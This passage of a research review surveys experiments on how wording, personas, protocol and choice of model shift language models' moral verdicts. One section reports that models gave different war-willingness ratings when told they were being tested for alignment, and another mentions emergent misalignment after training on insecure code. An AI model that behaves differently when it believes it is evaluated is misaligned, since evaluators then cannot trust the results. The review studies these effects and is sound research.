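| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view |
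|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All models | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

DeepSeek's verdicts seem to flip less often after surface edits than with no edits, largely because the noise floor (the flip rate with no edits) comes from three runs and so overstates how often chance alone would flip a verdict. Once this is accounted for, surface edits probably had a small effect across the four models.

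Persuasion cues meant to increase blame moved 1,931 verdicts from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and only 601 the other way. Counting all flips together hides this pattern and makes the persuasion cues look less influential than they are. The strongest cue for increasing blame was a report that other people disapproved, which raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Cues meant to reduce blame were less predictable. When narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong, the share of verdicts placing the fault on them alone rose by 1.9 percentage points.

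Point-of-view changes had by far the largest effect, and 37.9% of the dilemmas kept the same verdict under every surface edit but flipped under a point-of-view change. The posts were already in the first person, so the "first-person" variant kept the narrator's perspective, removed the references to Reddit and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person variant.

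The instructions changed along with the text. For the original posts, the prompt named the forum and offered labels such as "Not the Asshole". For the rewritten ones, it asked about fault and offered labels such as "Not_At_Fault". Much of the 24.3% may come from the new question and labels, whose effects the previous section described, or from the missing forum name. Some of those flips would be reasonable, since a person can be at fault without being an asshole. A model that sees the forum's name may predict how its users would vote rather than judge the case.

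Verdicts flipped most often in close cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give two flip rates, 54.0% and 30.2%, for cases in which the model first found no one at fault, but both times they describe this verdict as the most fragile. Verdicts against the other party were the most stable. How much a flip matters also varies by model. Only 28% of GPT-4.1's flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, compared with 78% of Qwen's, so labels that recorded only whether the narrator was to blame would hide most of GPT-4.1's instability.

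### When a retelling gives a reason to judge differently

In one post, the narrator's girlfriend, who often gets anxious after caffeine, asks him to make her an Earl Grey. He asks whether she is sure and gently tries to talk her out of it. She feels judged, and says that if the tea made her anxious, she could no longer talk to him about it. He ends by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models found no one at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

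The variant replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models then switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Claude called him "paternalistic", and Qwen called him "judgmental and unsupportive". Across all the variants of this post, 24 of the 26 flips changed whether he was to blame.

He did the same thing in both versions, so the change in verdict was a mistake if the verdict covers only the nudge. If it also covers his attitude, the new sentence is evidence, because a man who doubts himself seems more likely to listen next time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as a reason for suspicion. People do this too, but an ideal judge who knows every relevant fact would not need to infer any from the narrator's tone. The designer can partly settle what the verdict covers by asking about the act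 alone.

Third-person narration raises a similar problem. A neutral narrator may deserve more trust than a person defending themselves. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also concede that their rewrites can change how deliberate an act seems. But trust in the narrator cannot explain why the first-person variant flipped nearly as many verdicts as the third-person one.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, deliberately made changes that also affect people's moral judgments. They started with 302 short dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, and made variants that spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Each figure averages over three forms of the question and both orders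 of the options, so the effects of answer format should largely cancel out.

The researchers then gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. Replacing strangers with family shifted people's verdicts most, by 12.2 points, followed by describing suffering vividly (10.5) and stating the benefits explicitly (8.3). For most of the models, stating the benefits explicitly had the largest effect.

Agreement with people is a poor standard for a simulated ideal judge, though. Stating the benefits explicitly may supply a fact that the original left vague, and a well-informed judge should respond to it. Mentioning terrified screams adds little if the judge already knows how much the victims suffer, so Firth's dispassionate observer should hardly respond to them. The family variant is harder to classify, because an impartial judge has no favourites but could still hold that parents owe more to their own child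 than to a stranger.

### Irrelevant stories before the case

Other experiments leave the case unchanged and add text around it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* uses 30 short stories and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In a pleasant story, you have a slow Saturday breakfast. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo, and in an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a railway station. The set excludes extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties.

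The main test presented a story, then the word "Later", then a scenario with two options. Many of the scenarios, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, had an obvious answer. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the option that followed the moral rule in these easy cases.

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
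| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The study's main result, a shift of over 30%, comes from Llama, whose probability fell by 29.7 points, or 31% of its starting value. Neutral stories, which work much like placebo wording, lowered it by 20.5 points on their own. This suggests that most of Llama's drop came from having any story before the question. In Qwen, neutral stories barely changed the probability while unpleasant ones lowered it by 12 points, so the unpleasant content mattered there. The probability for GPT-4.1, the only large model in the table, changed by about one point.

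The same stories had different effects when the models judged 250 Reddit posts. Qwen blamed the poster alone in 48.5% of cases without a story, 22.1% after a neutral one and 12.4% after an unpleasant one. Here too, most of the change comes from having a story at all. The stories had no clear effect on GPT-4.1's verdicts on the posts. But on a third set of scenarios, where the possible answers were "It's good", "It's acceptable" and "It's wrong", neutral stories raised the probability it gave to "It's wrong" from 29.0% to 35.5%. GPT-4.1's verdicts in the table may have stayed steady partly because those cases were easy.

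The researchers also told the models to ignore morally irrelevant context, but this didn't reliably reduce the effect and increased it in Gemma and Llama. Describing a judge as dispassionate may therefore not make it so, although the models that got worse are very small. Letting the model reason first worked better and left only a small effect in the easy cases.

Qwen's reasoning also suggests why the stories had an effect. It used the bad experience to predict how the person would behave, and included the line "maybe the user is in a bad mood". The question in the prompt was "Which of the following would you do?", and a person's mood is relevant to predicting what they would do but not to judging what would be right.

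More recent models pass a milder version of the test. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks for advice on a dilemma. Remarks about the weather did not sway Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Pro. All four changed their advice when the user added a relevant obstacle, though Claude barely moved towards acting in dilemmas about risky actions by AI systems. Emotional stories may still sway newer models, since small talk about the weather is easier to ignore than a drunk man pulling at one's sleeve.

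### Moving the explanation and the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested changes of protocol, which leave the case itself unchanged. They compared their usual layout, in which the verdict comes before the explanation, with three others. The first asked for the explanation before the verdict, the second moved the instructions to the system prompt (a separate message that developers use for standing instructions), and the third sent the dilemma with no instructions.

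This test used 1,200 texts, of which 100 were unmodified posts and 1,100 were rewritten ones. The table gives the flip rates for the unmodified posts, measured against the usual layout.

| Model | Explanation first | System prompt | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
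| All models | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Asking for the explanation first raised the share of verdicts that blamed everyone or no one from 15.2% to 20.5%. A model that has to set out both sides before it gives a verdict may be less likely to blame only one. Moving the instructions to the system prompt instead raised the share that blamed exactly one party, from 71.0% to 78.8%. But the system-prompt version also shortened the definitions of the labels. The definition of "No Assholes Here", for example, lost the words "Nobody needs to be held accountable". Some of GPT-4.1's 39% could be due to these cuts.

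The results for all 1,200 texts are less clear. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that any two of the three layouts with instructions agreed on 67.6% of verdicts (kappa 0.55), but their breakdown by model gives between 70.8% and 77.6%. An average cannot be lower than every figure in it, so the two calculations must differ. Under both, changing the layout altered between a fifth and a third of the verdicts.

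Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's samples do not support their conclusion that the protocol matters more than any change to the text. For the protocol test, they chose 1,200 texts so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts appeared equally often. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, which is the most stable category. The protocol test therefore had a much larger share of fragile cases than the test of rewritten posts, and the 8.3% noise floor from the full collection is probably too low for it. The effect of layout is very likely real, but its size relative to the effect of retelling is unknown.

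Tennant and colleagues found a related effect in newer models. They gave each model one consideration for an act and one against, either together or in successive messages. Splitting the considerations across messages changed whether the model advised acting in 10–24% of cases, depending on the model, and reversing their order did so in 13–22%. Models tended to follow whichever consideration came last, but the average effect was clear only when the considerations arrived in separate messages. The study did not rerun identical conversations, so some of these changes may be noise. A user who raises a point later may also seem to be stressing it, which would make some shift toward that point reasonable. A designer can avoid the problem by putting the whole case in one message.

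### Where the "moral judge" comes from

On the 100 unmodified posts, removing the instructions lowered the share of verdicts that placed the fault on the narrator alone from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of replies contained no verdict. The models mostly offered reassurance and practical advice instead. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the influence of the task's structure "moral scaffolding". On their reading, the instructions and labels produce the "moral judge" seen in the other layouts, and the models don't behave that way by default.

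This measurement is imperfect because another model sorted the free replies, and even the two human annotators reached a kappa of only 0.57 on that task. In a check on 59 replies, the sorting model matched one annotator on 47.5% and the other on 55.9%. It found no verdict in 40% of the replies, compared with 15–19% for the humans, so it probably missed some gentle criticism of the narrator. Much of the 55.0% flip rate could therefore be sorting error. The fall in blame is more certain, because even if every reply without a verdict had really blamed the narrator, the share would have risen only to 30.2%, still well below 38.2%. The sorting model also agreed closely with people on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator.

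It is less clear which missing part of the prompt was responsible, because four were removed at once. The usual prompt told the model that it was "a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas", asked for a verdict, defined the labels and limited the explanation to one paragraph. Huang's models also answered in free text, but Huang asked them for a decision, and their answers closely tracked their graded ratings. The missing request for a verdict is therefore a likelier cause than the free-text format.

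Some of the change may be appropriate, since a person who describes a painful quarrel often wants support more than a ruling. But these posts ask whether the narrator was wrong, and a reassuring reply may not answer that. For a simulated ideal judge, the result matters most in choosing what to compare it with. If a designer compares an ideal-judge prompt that has a fixed set of answers with a model's unprompted reply, the added blame may seem to come from ideal reflection when asking for a verdict would have been enough to produce it.

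### Reasoning models and disagreement between models

If layout affects the verdict because the model answers too quickly, reasoning should reduce the effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the same 1,200 texts to four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B), using the three layouts with instructions. Overall, 19.4% of the models' verdicts flipped.

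Two of these models have close counterparts that do not reason at length, and they were only slightly more consistent than those counterparts. Claude gave the same verdict under all three layouts in 69.2% of cases with extended thinking and 67.8% without it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 61.3%, compared with 58.6% for DeepSeek V3. The difference was much larger between o3-mini (78.4%) and GPT-4.1 (58.9%), but those two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause.

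In their written reasoning, models checked their conclusions most often on the cases where their verdicts were least stable. Verdicts agreed across layouts in 37.9% of cases where the model checked itself every time, compared with 76.2% where it never did. Hard cases probably cause both the checking and the instability, since the same cases tended to prompt checking in different models, so these figures do not mean that checking makes verdicts worse.

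The four original models also disagreed with one another on the unmodified posts. Each pair gave the same verdict in 63.4% to 77.3% of cases, with kappas from 0.32 to 0.62. Replacing one model with another would change about 29% of verdicts on average, far more than trivial edits to the text did. When a variant flipped at least one model's verdict, agreement between models rose by 1.8 points, which suggests that many flips moved an outlier towards the majority.

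### Telling the model that it is being tested

An ideal-judge prompt can easily read like a test of the model's morals, which may also affect the answer. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of low and high probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

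The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, and all 20 models gave lower ratings. The drop ranged from 5.41 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 26.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose ratings ended close to zero in every scenario. These are recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the effect also occurs in newer and larger systems.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The probability of success had the largest influence in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest influence in 12 when it was included. This happened mainly because success counted for less. When Chupilkin measured each influence in standard deviations of the model's own ratings, to allow for their narrower range, the influence of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79, while that of civilian victims barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.88.

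The influence of military victims fell from 0.33 to 0.12. A model could reasonably read the sentence as a request to apply human values, which could explain its greater reluctance to start a war. That reading does not easily explain the drop, though, because human values presumably include the lives of soldiers. Chupilkin describes the pattern as a selective suppression of the considerations that justify war.

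The experiment had no placebo sentence, so it cannot show whether "tested", "alignment" or "human values" caused the effect, or whether any opening sentence would have had some effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) partly answers this with a different task, which measures how far a model's own values bias its answers. A note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, without mentioning alignment or human values, greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models.

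## How the persona given to the model moves the verdict

The example prompt opens with "You are a wise judge of moral questions." Suppose the designer replaces that line with "You are a conservative friend of Dana's brother" and ends the prompt with "What would you do in Dana's place?" The judge's identity changes from a wise person to a conservative one, and the judge's standpoint changes because a friend of the brother has a side in the quarrel. The question also changes from what is permissible to what someone would do. Any of these changes could reverse the verdict, and some experiments on personas make two of them at once.

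### Who the judge is

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests how identity affects verdicts, using 131 relationship disputes from "Am I the Asshole?" chosen because human readers were evenly divided on them. Four models rated who was to blame, from 1 (strongly the narrator) to 5 (strongly the other party). The average human score was 3. The models rated the posts with no persona and as 500 invented people, each with an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and set of personality traits. One might be a 30-year-old middle-class Brazilian woman of the libertarian left who is sociable and anxious.

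Without a persona, GPT-4o scored 2.86 on average, a slight lean against the narrator. Its average was lower with every group of personas, so personas made it harsher on the narrator. They made Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B more lenient. A designer who assumed that these two models would respond to a persona as GPT-4o did would therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

GPT-4o always moved the same way, even with opposite personas such as agreeable and disagreeable people, so the traits do not easily explain the shift. Perhaps any persona affects the verdict, much as any story before the question did in the experiment on irrelevant stories. Liu and colleagues could have tested this with a persona that had no morally relevant traits, but they did not.

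The average effect was also small. In a further test with 100 of the personas, GPT-4o scored 2.72, 0.14 below its score without a persona. Reversing the order of the two answers lowered the score by almost as much, to 2.59. For Llama 4 Maverick, the reversal raised the score from 2.71, which leaned against the narrator, to a neutral 3.05. Individual verdicts could still have changed more than these averages did, since shifts towards and away from the narrator cancel out. The study doesn't report how often a persona changed who was judged more to blame.

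Political ideology and personality made the most difference. Personas on the authoritarian right blamed the narrator most and those on the libertarian left least, while conscientious personas were harsher than open or agreeable ones. Social class had no clear effect. In GPT-4o, even the most lenient groups had averages below 3, so the persona changed how much blame the narrator received but not which party received more on average.

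Liu and colleagues then had disagreeing personas debate each other for up to five turns. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, so the choice of personas partly determines whether a panel of simulated judges reaches a verdict. By the end, the models gave a higher probability to their chosen score whether or not they had changed it, so a more confident verdict after a debate is not necessarily a better one.

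Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, could compare personas with the people they described, because the original self-driving-car experiment recorded its participants' backgrounds. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B 10,000 scenarios and 14 personas in seven opposing pairs, such as "a conservative person" and "a progressive person". For each persona they calculated nine preferences, including those for sparing the young and sparing people who obey the law. Each preference runs from −1 to 1, and the distance between two personas is

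d = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two personas' values for preference i.

GPT-4o exaggerated the political difference on this measure. Its conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, while conservative and progressive people were only about 0.1 apart. The conservative persona tended to save people of higher social status, and the progressive persona tended to save people of lower status. GPT-4o understated the age difference. Its older and younger personas were only 0.06 apart, while older and younger people were 0.33 apart.

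Giving GPT-4o a persona did not reliably make its preferences resemble those of the people described. Without a persona, its preferences were at a distance of 0.85 from those of people in general. With one, they were closer than that to the matching group's for only six of the 14 personas, and the progressive persona was the furthest away, at 1.16. GPT-3.5 did better, with 13 of 14. Kim and colleagues generated their scenarios by Takemoto's method, which Oh and Demberg found pairs labels and outcomes unevenly, so a preference for "Case 1" may have distorted these figures. It would distort the distance between two personas less, because a bias they share largely cancels out.

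### Values that persist across personas

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) had seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answer two psychological questionnaires as 200 randomly generated people. Each question had six options, and on average about 60% of a model's answers to a question were the same option.

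The researchers measured this persistence with an inertia index, which is one minus the normalized entropy of the answers across personas. The index is 0 if the answers spread evenly over the six options and 1 if every persona gives the same answer. It averaged 0.50 for questions about fairness and 0.46 for questions about harm, but only 0.20 for loyalty to one's group, 0.19 for authority and 0.17 for purity.

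The persona's religion had a large effect on some answers. In the three models for which the researchers could separate the effects of single traits, the average score for valuing tradition was 2.48 for non-religious personas and 4.32 for Orthodox ones. Religion had only a small effect on universalism, a value close to fairness and concern for others. The persona's sex hardly affected any value.

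The researchers also generated three separate sets of 200 personas and found that average answers correlated at about 0.99 between sets. They took this as evidence that the pattern comes from the models. But random sets of that size contain much the same mix of people, so their averages would agree even if each persona had a large effect. The concentration of individual answers is better evidence, but an accurate simulation of people could also produce it. More than 90% of the answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet strongly agreed that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do, and most people of any background would presumably say something similar.

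These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, who chose disputes on which people were split. People in a dispute can all value fairness and still disagree about who was unfair. A persona therefore probably matters more for a verdict on a dispute that splits people than for a general principle, although neither experiment tested this directly. How much a persona changes the answers may also depend on the model. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) examines this with one of the same questionnaires.

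If a prompt describes a simulated ideal judge's impartiality and knowledge but not its moral values, the judge will probably keep the model's usual emphasis on harm and fairness. The designer may then attribute that emphasis to the ideal conditions, even though the model would have shown it in almost any role.

### Where the judge stands

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick to imagine being either the narrator of each dispute or the narrator's opponent. The posts stayed the same. The table gives average scores on the same scale, where higher means less blame for the narrator.

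| Standpoint | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outside judge | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Both models' verdicts favoured whichever side the prompt put them on. Moving GPT-4o from the narrator's place to the opponent's changed its score by 1.48 points, about ten times the average effect of giving it a persona. The prompt invited the model to take a side, so this is not a failure of impartiality. But a designer who makes the judge "a caring friend of Dana's" to get a kinder tone may also get verdicts that favour Dana.

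One could try to build an impartial judge by averaging both parties' verdicts. For GPT-4o, the average score is 2.56, close to the outside judge's 2.72. For Llama, it is 3.06, which would put slightly more blame on the other party, while the outside judge blames the narrator. Giving both sides equal weight and belonging to neither side are both reasonable ideas of impartiality, but for Llama they appear to produce different labels. This evidence is weak because Llama's scores moved just as much when Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answers.

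In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models answers to a moral questionnaire that either endorsed or rejected a value, such as care or respect for authority, and tested them in three roles. In the stakeholder role, the answers described the model's own outlook, and it gave its opinion on 62 political statements. In the observer role, the answers belonged to another person, and the model predicted that person's opinions. As a political strategist, the model chose positions to attract a voter with those values.

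The opinions place each model on a map with an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. The table shows how far apart the models' positions were, on average, when the answers endorsed a value and when they rejected it.

| Assigned value | Stakeholder | Observer | Strategist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 3.67 | 5.37 | 6.08 |
| Deontology (duties and rules) | 3.07 | 2.60 | 4.56 |
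| Care | 7.92 | 8.59 | 10.96 |
| Fairness | 8.62 | 8.65 | 11.65 |
| Loyalty | 6.16 | 7.28 | 9.04 |
| Authority | 7.61 | 8.55 | 10.15 |
| Purity | 5.52 | 5.99 | 7.39 |

Observers shifted more than stakeholders on six of the seven values, although the difference for fairness was negligible. On deontology, stakeholders shifted more. Strategists shifted most on every value, perhaps because someone trying to win a voter has a reason to exaggerate.

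The observer in this experiment is very different from Smith's impartial spectator because it reports another person's views and makes no judgments of its own. The question changed too, from what the model thinks to what the person would answer, so the larger shifts could come from asking for a prediction rather than from the observer's standpoint. The answers are also political opinions, which may not shift in the same way as verdicts on a case.

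Still, the distinction matters when wording an ideal-judge prompt. "You are an impartial judge" resembles the stakeholder role, while "What would an impartial judge decide?" resembles the observer role. If the same pattern holds, a model given the second wording would follow the description more closely and rely less on its own defaults. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate, from 1 to 5, how far the models' stated reasons rested on the assigned value. For utilitarianism, the rating rose from 3.35 for stakeholders to 4.26 for observers, which supports this idea. But it fell slightly for fairness, from 3.89 to 3.71, and also fell for deontology.

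The way the prompt conveyed the value also mattered. One version of the stakeholder role left out the questionnaire answers and stated only that the model strongly endorsed or rejected utilitarianism. The models then moved in much less consistent directions on the map, and their score dropped from 0.75 to 0.22 on a scale where 1 means that all of them moved in the same direction. With deontology, the average shift on the social axis reversed direction. A bare word such as "impartial" could leave just as much open to interpretation by each model, and a few sample verdicts might constrain it better.

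### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* varies the question while keeping the cases the same. In each case, someone witnesses a fraud, burglary or assault committed by anyone from a stranger to a close relative. For every combination of four levels of severity and four of closeness, six models answered whether reporting the wrongdoer is right, whether people do it, and whether the model itself would do it.

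The models chose reporting in more than 90% of cases on average when asked what was right, and in more than 90% when asked what they would do themselves. When asked what people would do, they chose reporting in only about half. For example, when the witness's best friend had burgled a home, o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people would not do it, citing loyalty as a reason. For all the models, the wrongdoer's closeness to the witness affected predictions about people much more than judgments of what is right.

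These answers don't contradict each other, since people often fail to do what is right. A designer who words a question as a prediction, such as "What would a wise person do?", risks bringing loyalty into the answer. The word "wise" may prevent this by suggesting someone who does the right thing, but the experiment did not include such a question.

"What would you do?" is an unreliable substitute for "What is right?" too. The study also tested four versions of OLMo, an open model. One judged reporting right in 84% of cases but said it would report in only 53%. Another judged reporting right in 58% of cases but predicted that people would report in 75%. DeepSeek V3.1 gave usable answers to almost every question about what is right or what people do, but to only 82% of questions about what it would do itself. The study attributes most unusable answers to technical errors, but errors unrelated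 to the wording should have affected all three types of question about equally.

Reporting a crime is a fairly clear duty, so the gaps between the questions might differ in cases where the duty is less clear. The study also can't confirm that people report about half of such crimes, because its four human annotators judged whether each crime should be reported, while the models predicted whether people would report it.

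### Experts and ideal observers

No published experiment appears to have compared a model's verdicts under a plain prompt with those it gives under the persona of an ethicist, an impartial spectator or an ideal observer. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) proposes that an artificial adviser could supply more knowledge and impartiality than the spectator people imagine for themselves, but the argument is philosophical. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) proposes comparing a model's default judgments with those it gives from a particular position, such as that of a rich or poor person, and with those it gives when the position it will occupy is unknown. Neuman promises data in the abstract, but the draft reports no results.

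Lee and colleagues came closest to using an expert persona when they chose the pairs for their test of omission bias with a panel of five simulated philosophers, each from a different school of ethics. The panel disagreed on 218 of the 657 pairs it answered (33%). The dilemmas came from a collection of deliberately ambiguous cases, so the rate for ordinary cases is probably lower. Even so, "You are an expert ethicist" does not specify a school, so the model has to choose one, and that choice can decide the verdict. Lee and colleagues did not compare the philosophers' verdicts with the model's default verdict, so their results do not show whether any of these personas changed it.

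Experiments with ordinary personas can show whether a model responds to a persona, in which direction, and on which kinds of question. They provide much less evidence about whether it can simulate an ideal judge. Kim and colleagues could compare a conservative persona with real conservatives and find that it was a caricature, but there are no ideal observers to survey. The tasks also differ, because a model playing an ordinary persona has to reproduce someone's typical loyalties and blind spots, while one playing an ideal judge has to remove them, so success at the first task would not imply success at the second.

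Some instructions that make sense for an ordinary persona are impossible to follow for an ideal one. Kim and colleagues told their models to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". A model may be able to roughly reproduce the knowledge of a person with a high-school education, but not that of an omniscient observer.

An ideal persona might also change the verdicts very little, and that result would be hard to interpret. Neuman suggests that training after pretraining may reward the language of fairness, inclusion and avoiding harm. A model trained this way may already answer much as it would if told to be impartial. If adding "You are an impartial judge" left every verdict unchanged, the designer could not tell whether the model was already impartial or had ignored the sentence.

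A change in the blame score would also be ambiguous. The average member of Liu and colleagues' invented crowd, who had no special wisdom or impartiality, lowered GPT-4o's average score by 0.14, so an equal drop under "You are an ideal observer" would not show that ideal judges are stricter with narrators.

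## How the choice of model moves the verdict

Two developers could send the same prompt about Dana to different models and get different labels. The models might have different default verdicts, or one might give the same verdict on every run while the other's verdict varies. The opening line about a wise judge might also affect them differently, just as personas made GPT-4o harsher on narrators and Llama 4 Maverick more lenient.

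### Repeatability and response to a persona

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, first posted in November 2025, Costa, Alves and Vicente measured separately how repeatable a model's answers are and how much they change with the persona it is given. They gave 15 models from six families the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 scored questions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each answered with a rating from 0 to 5. Every model answered every question ten times as each of 100 personas, at a temperature of 0.1, for 30,000 ratings per model.

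Moral robustness, R, measures how closely a model repeats itself. The researchers took the standard deviation of the ten ratings for each persona and question, averaged these over all personas and questions, and inverted the result:

R = 1 / (average spread within a persona)

Moral susceptibility, S, measures how much the persona changes the answer. It is the standard deviation of the personas' mean ratings on each question, averaged over the 30 questions.

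Suppose two models rate how much respect for authority matters, four times as an army officer and four times as a punk musician:

| | Officer | Musician | Spread within a persona | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5, 5, 5, 4 (mean 4.75) | 1, 1, 1, 2 (mean 1.25) | 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Model B | 4, 4, 4, 2 (mean 3.5) | 2, 2, 2, 4 (mean 2.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With two personas, S is half the distance between their means, so for Model A it is (4.75 − 1.25)/2 = 1.75. Model A is the more repeatable model and also follows the persona more closely.

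The real models differed enormously in R and only modestly in S. This table shows eight of them:

| Model | R | Spread within a persona | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
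| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 33 times as robust as the least robust models, while the most susceptible model was only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least susceptible one. Model family accounted for nearly all the variation in robustness (η² = 0.963, where 1 would mean that models of the same family never differed). The researchers calculated η² on the logarithm of R, which keeps the two Claude models from dominating the result.

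The difference behind the factor of 33 is small in absolute terms. If nine ratings in a set of ten agree and the other is one point off, the set's standard deviation is 0.32. Grok 4's average spread is what we would see if almost every set contained one such rating, and Sonnet 4.5's is what we would see if about three sets in a hundred did. Even in Grok 4, changing the persona moved the ratings far more than rerunning the prompt did. R also falls quickly as the temperature rises, and would be infinite for any model that always gave its most likely rating.

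Across the 15 models, R and S were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest R, but its S was close to the middle of the range. If a designer runs an ideal-judge prompt ten times on this model and gets ten identical verdicts, the verdict is stable under that prompt, but a different persona might produce the opposite verdict just as reliably.

### Whether later training explains the differences

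Costa, Alves and Vicente infer that post-training mainly determines R and pretraining mainly determines S. They reason that R varies by model family but not by size, whereas S is similar across models, as one would expect if it came from text that all the developers used.

This correlation has other plausible explanations. Model families also differ in their pretraining data and in the software that runs them, so a difference between families does not show that post-training is the cause. The similarity in S is not good evidence about pretraining either, because every model played the same personas on the same six-point scale, which alone would keep the values close together.

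The claim that S does not depend on model family also has weak support. Family accounted for 54% of the variation in S (p = 0.137), but sorting the 15 models into six groups at random would account for about 36% on average (5/14). With so few models, the data can neither establish a family effect nor rule one out.

A better test is to train a model further and measure it again. Costa and Vicente (2026) did this with two GPT and two Qwen models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They trained one copy of each model on code with security flaws, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated tasks, and another on secure code. R fell by an average of 75% after training on the insecure code and 60% after training on the secure code. So later training can change repeatability even when the training material is harmless.

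S also rose by 70% on average after training on insecure code, which is more than the gap between the least and the most susceptible of the 15 earlier models. S can therefore change after pretraining. Harmless training had less effect on S in the follow-up tests. Secure code raised GPT-4o's S by 1% on a personality questionnaire, and good medical advice lowered S by 2% and 13% in two Qwen models. Ordinary post-training may leave S roughly unchanged, although training on a narrow set of examples is a poor substitute for the full post-training of an assistant.

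The experiment also makes S harder to interpret. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. Extreme ratings push the persona means apart, so a model's measured susceptibility can rise even if it doesn't portray the personas more accurately.

### One pretrained model, four moral outlooks

Later training can also change a model's default moral outlook. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a single pretrained model, Mistral 7B, to be helpful but not safe. They then made further versions using four constitutions, or written lists of principles. Another model used one of the constitutions to criticize and rewrite replies to harmful requests, and the rewritten replies became training examples.

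Three of the four constitutions drew on ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes; deontology; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. The fourth required the model to be subordinate to humans. Each version was trained on only 1,000 examples, half of them about safety.

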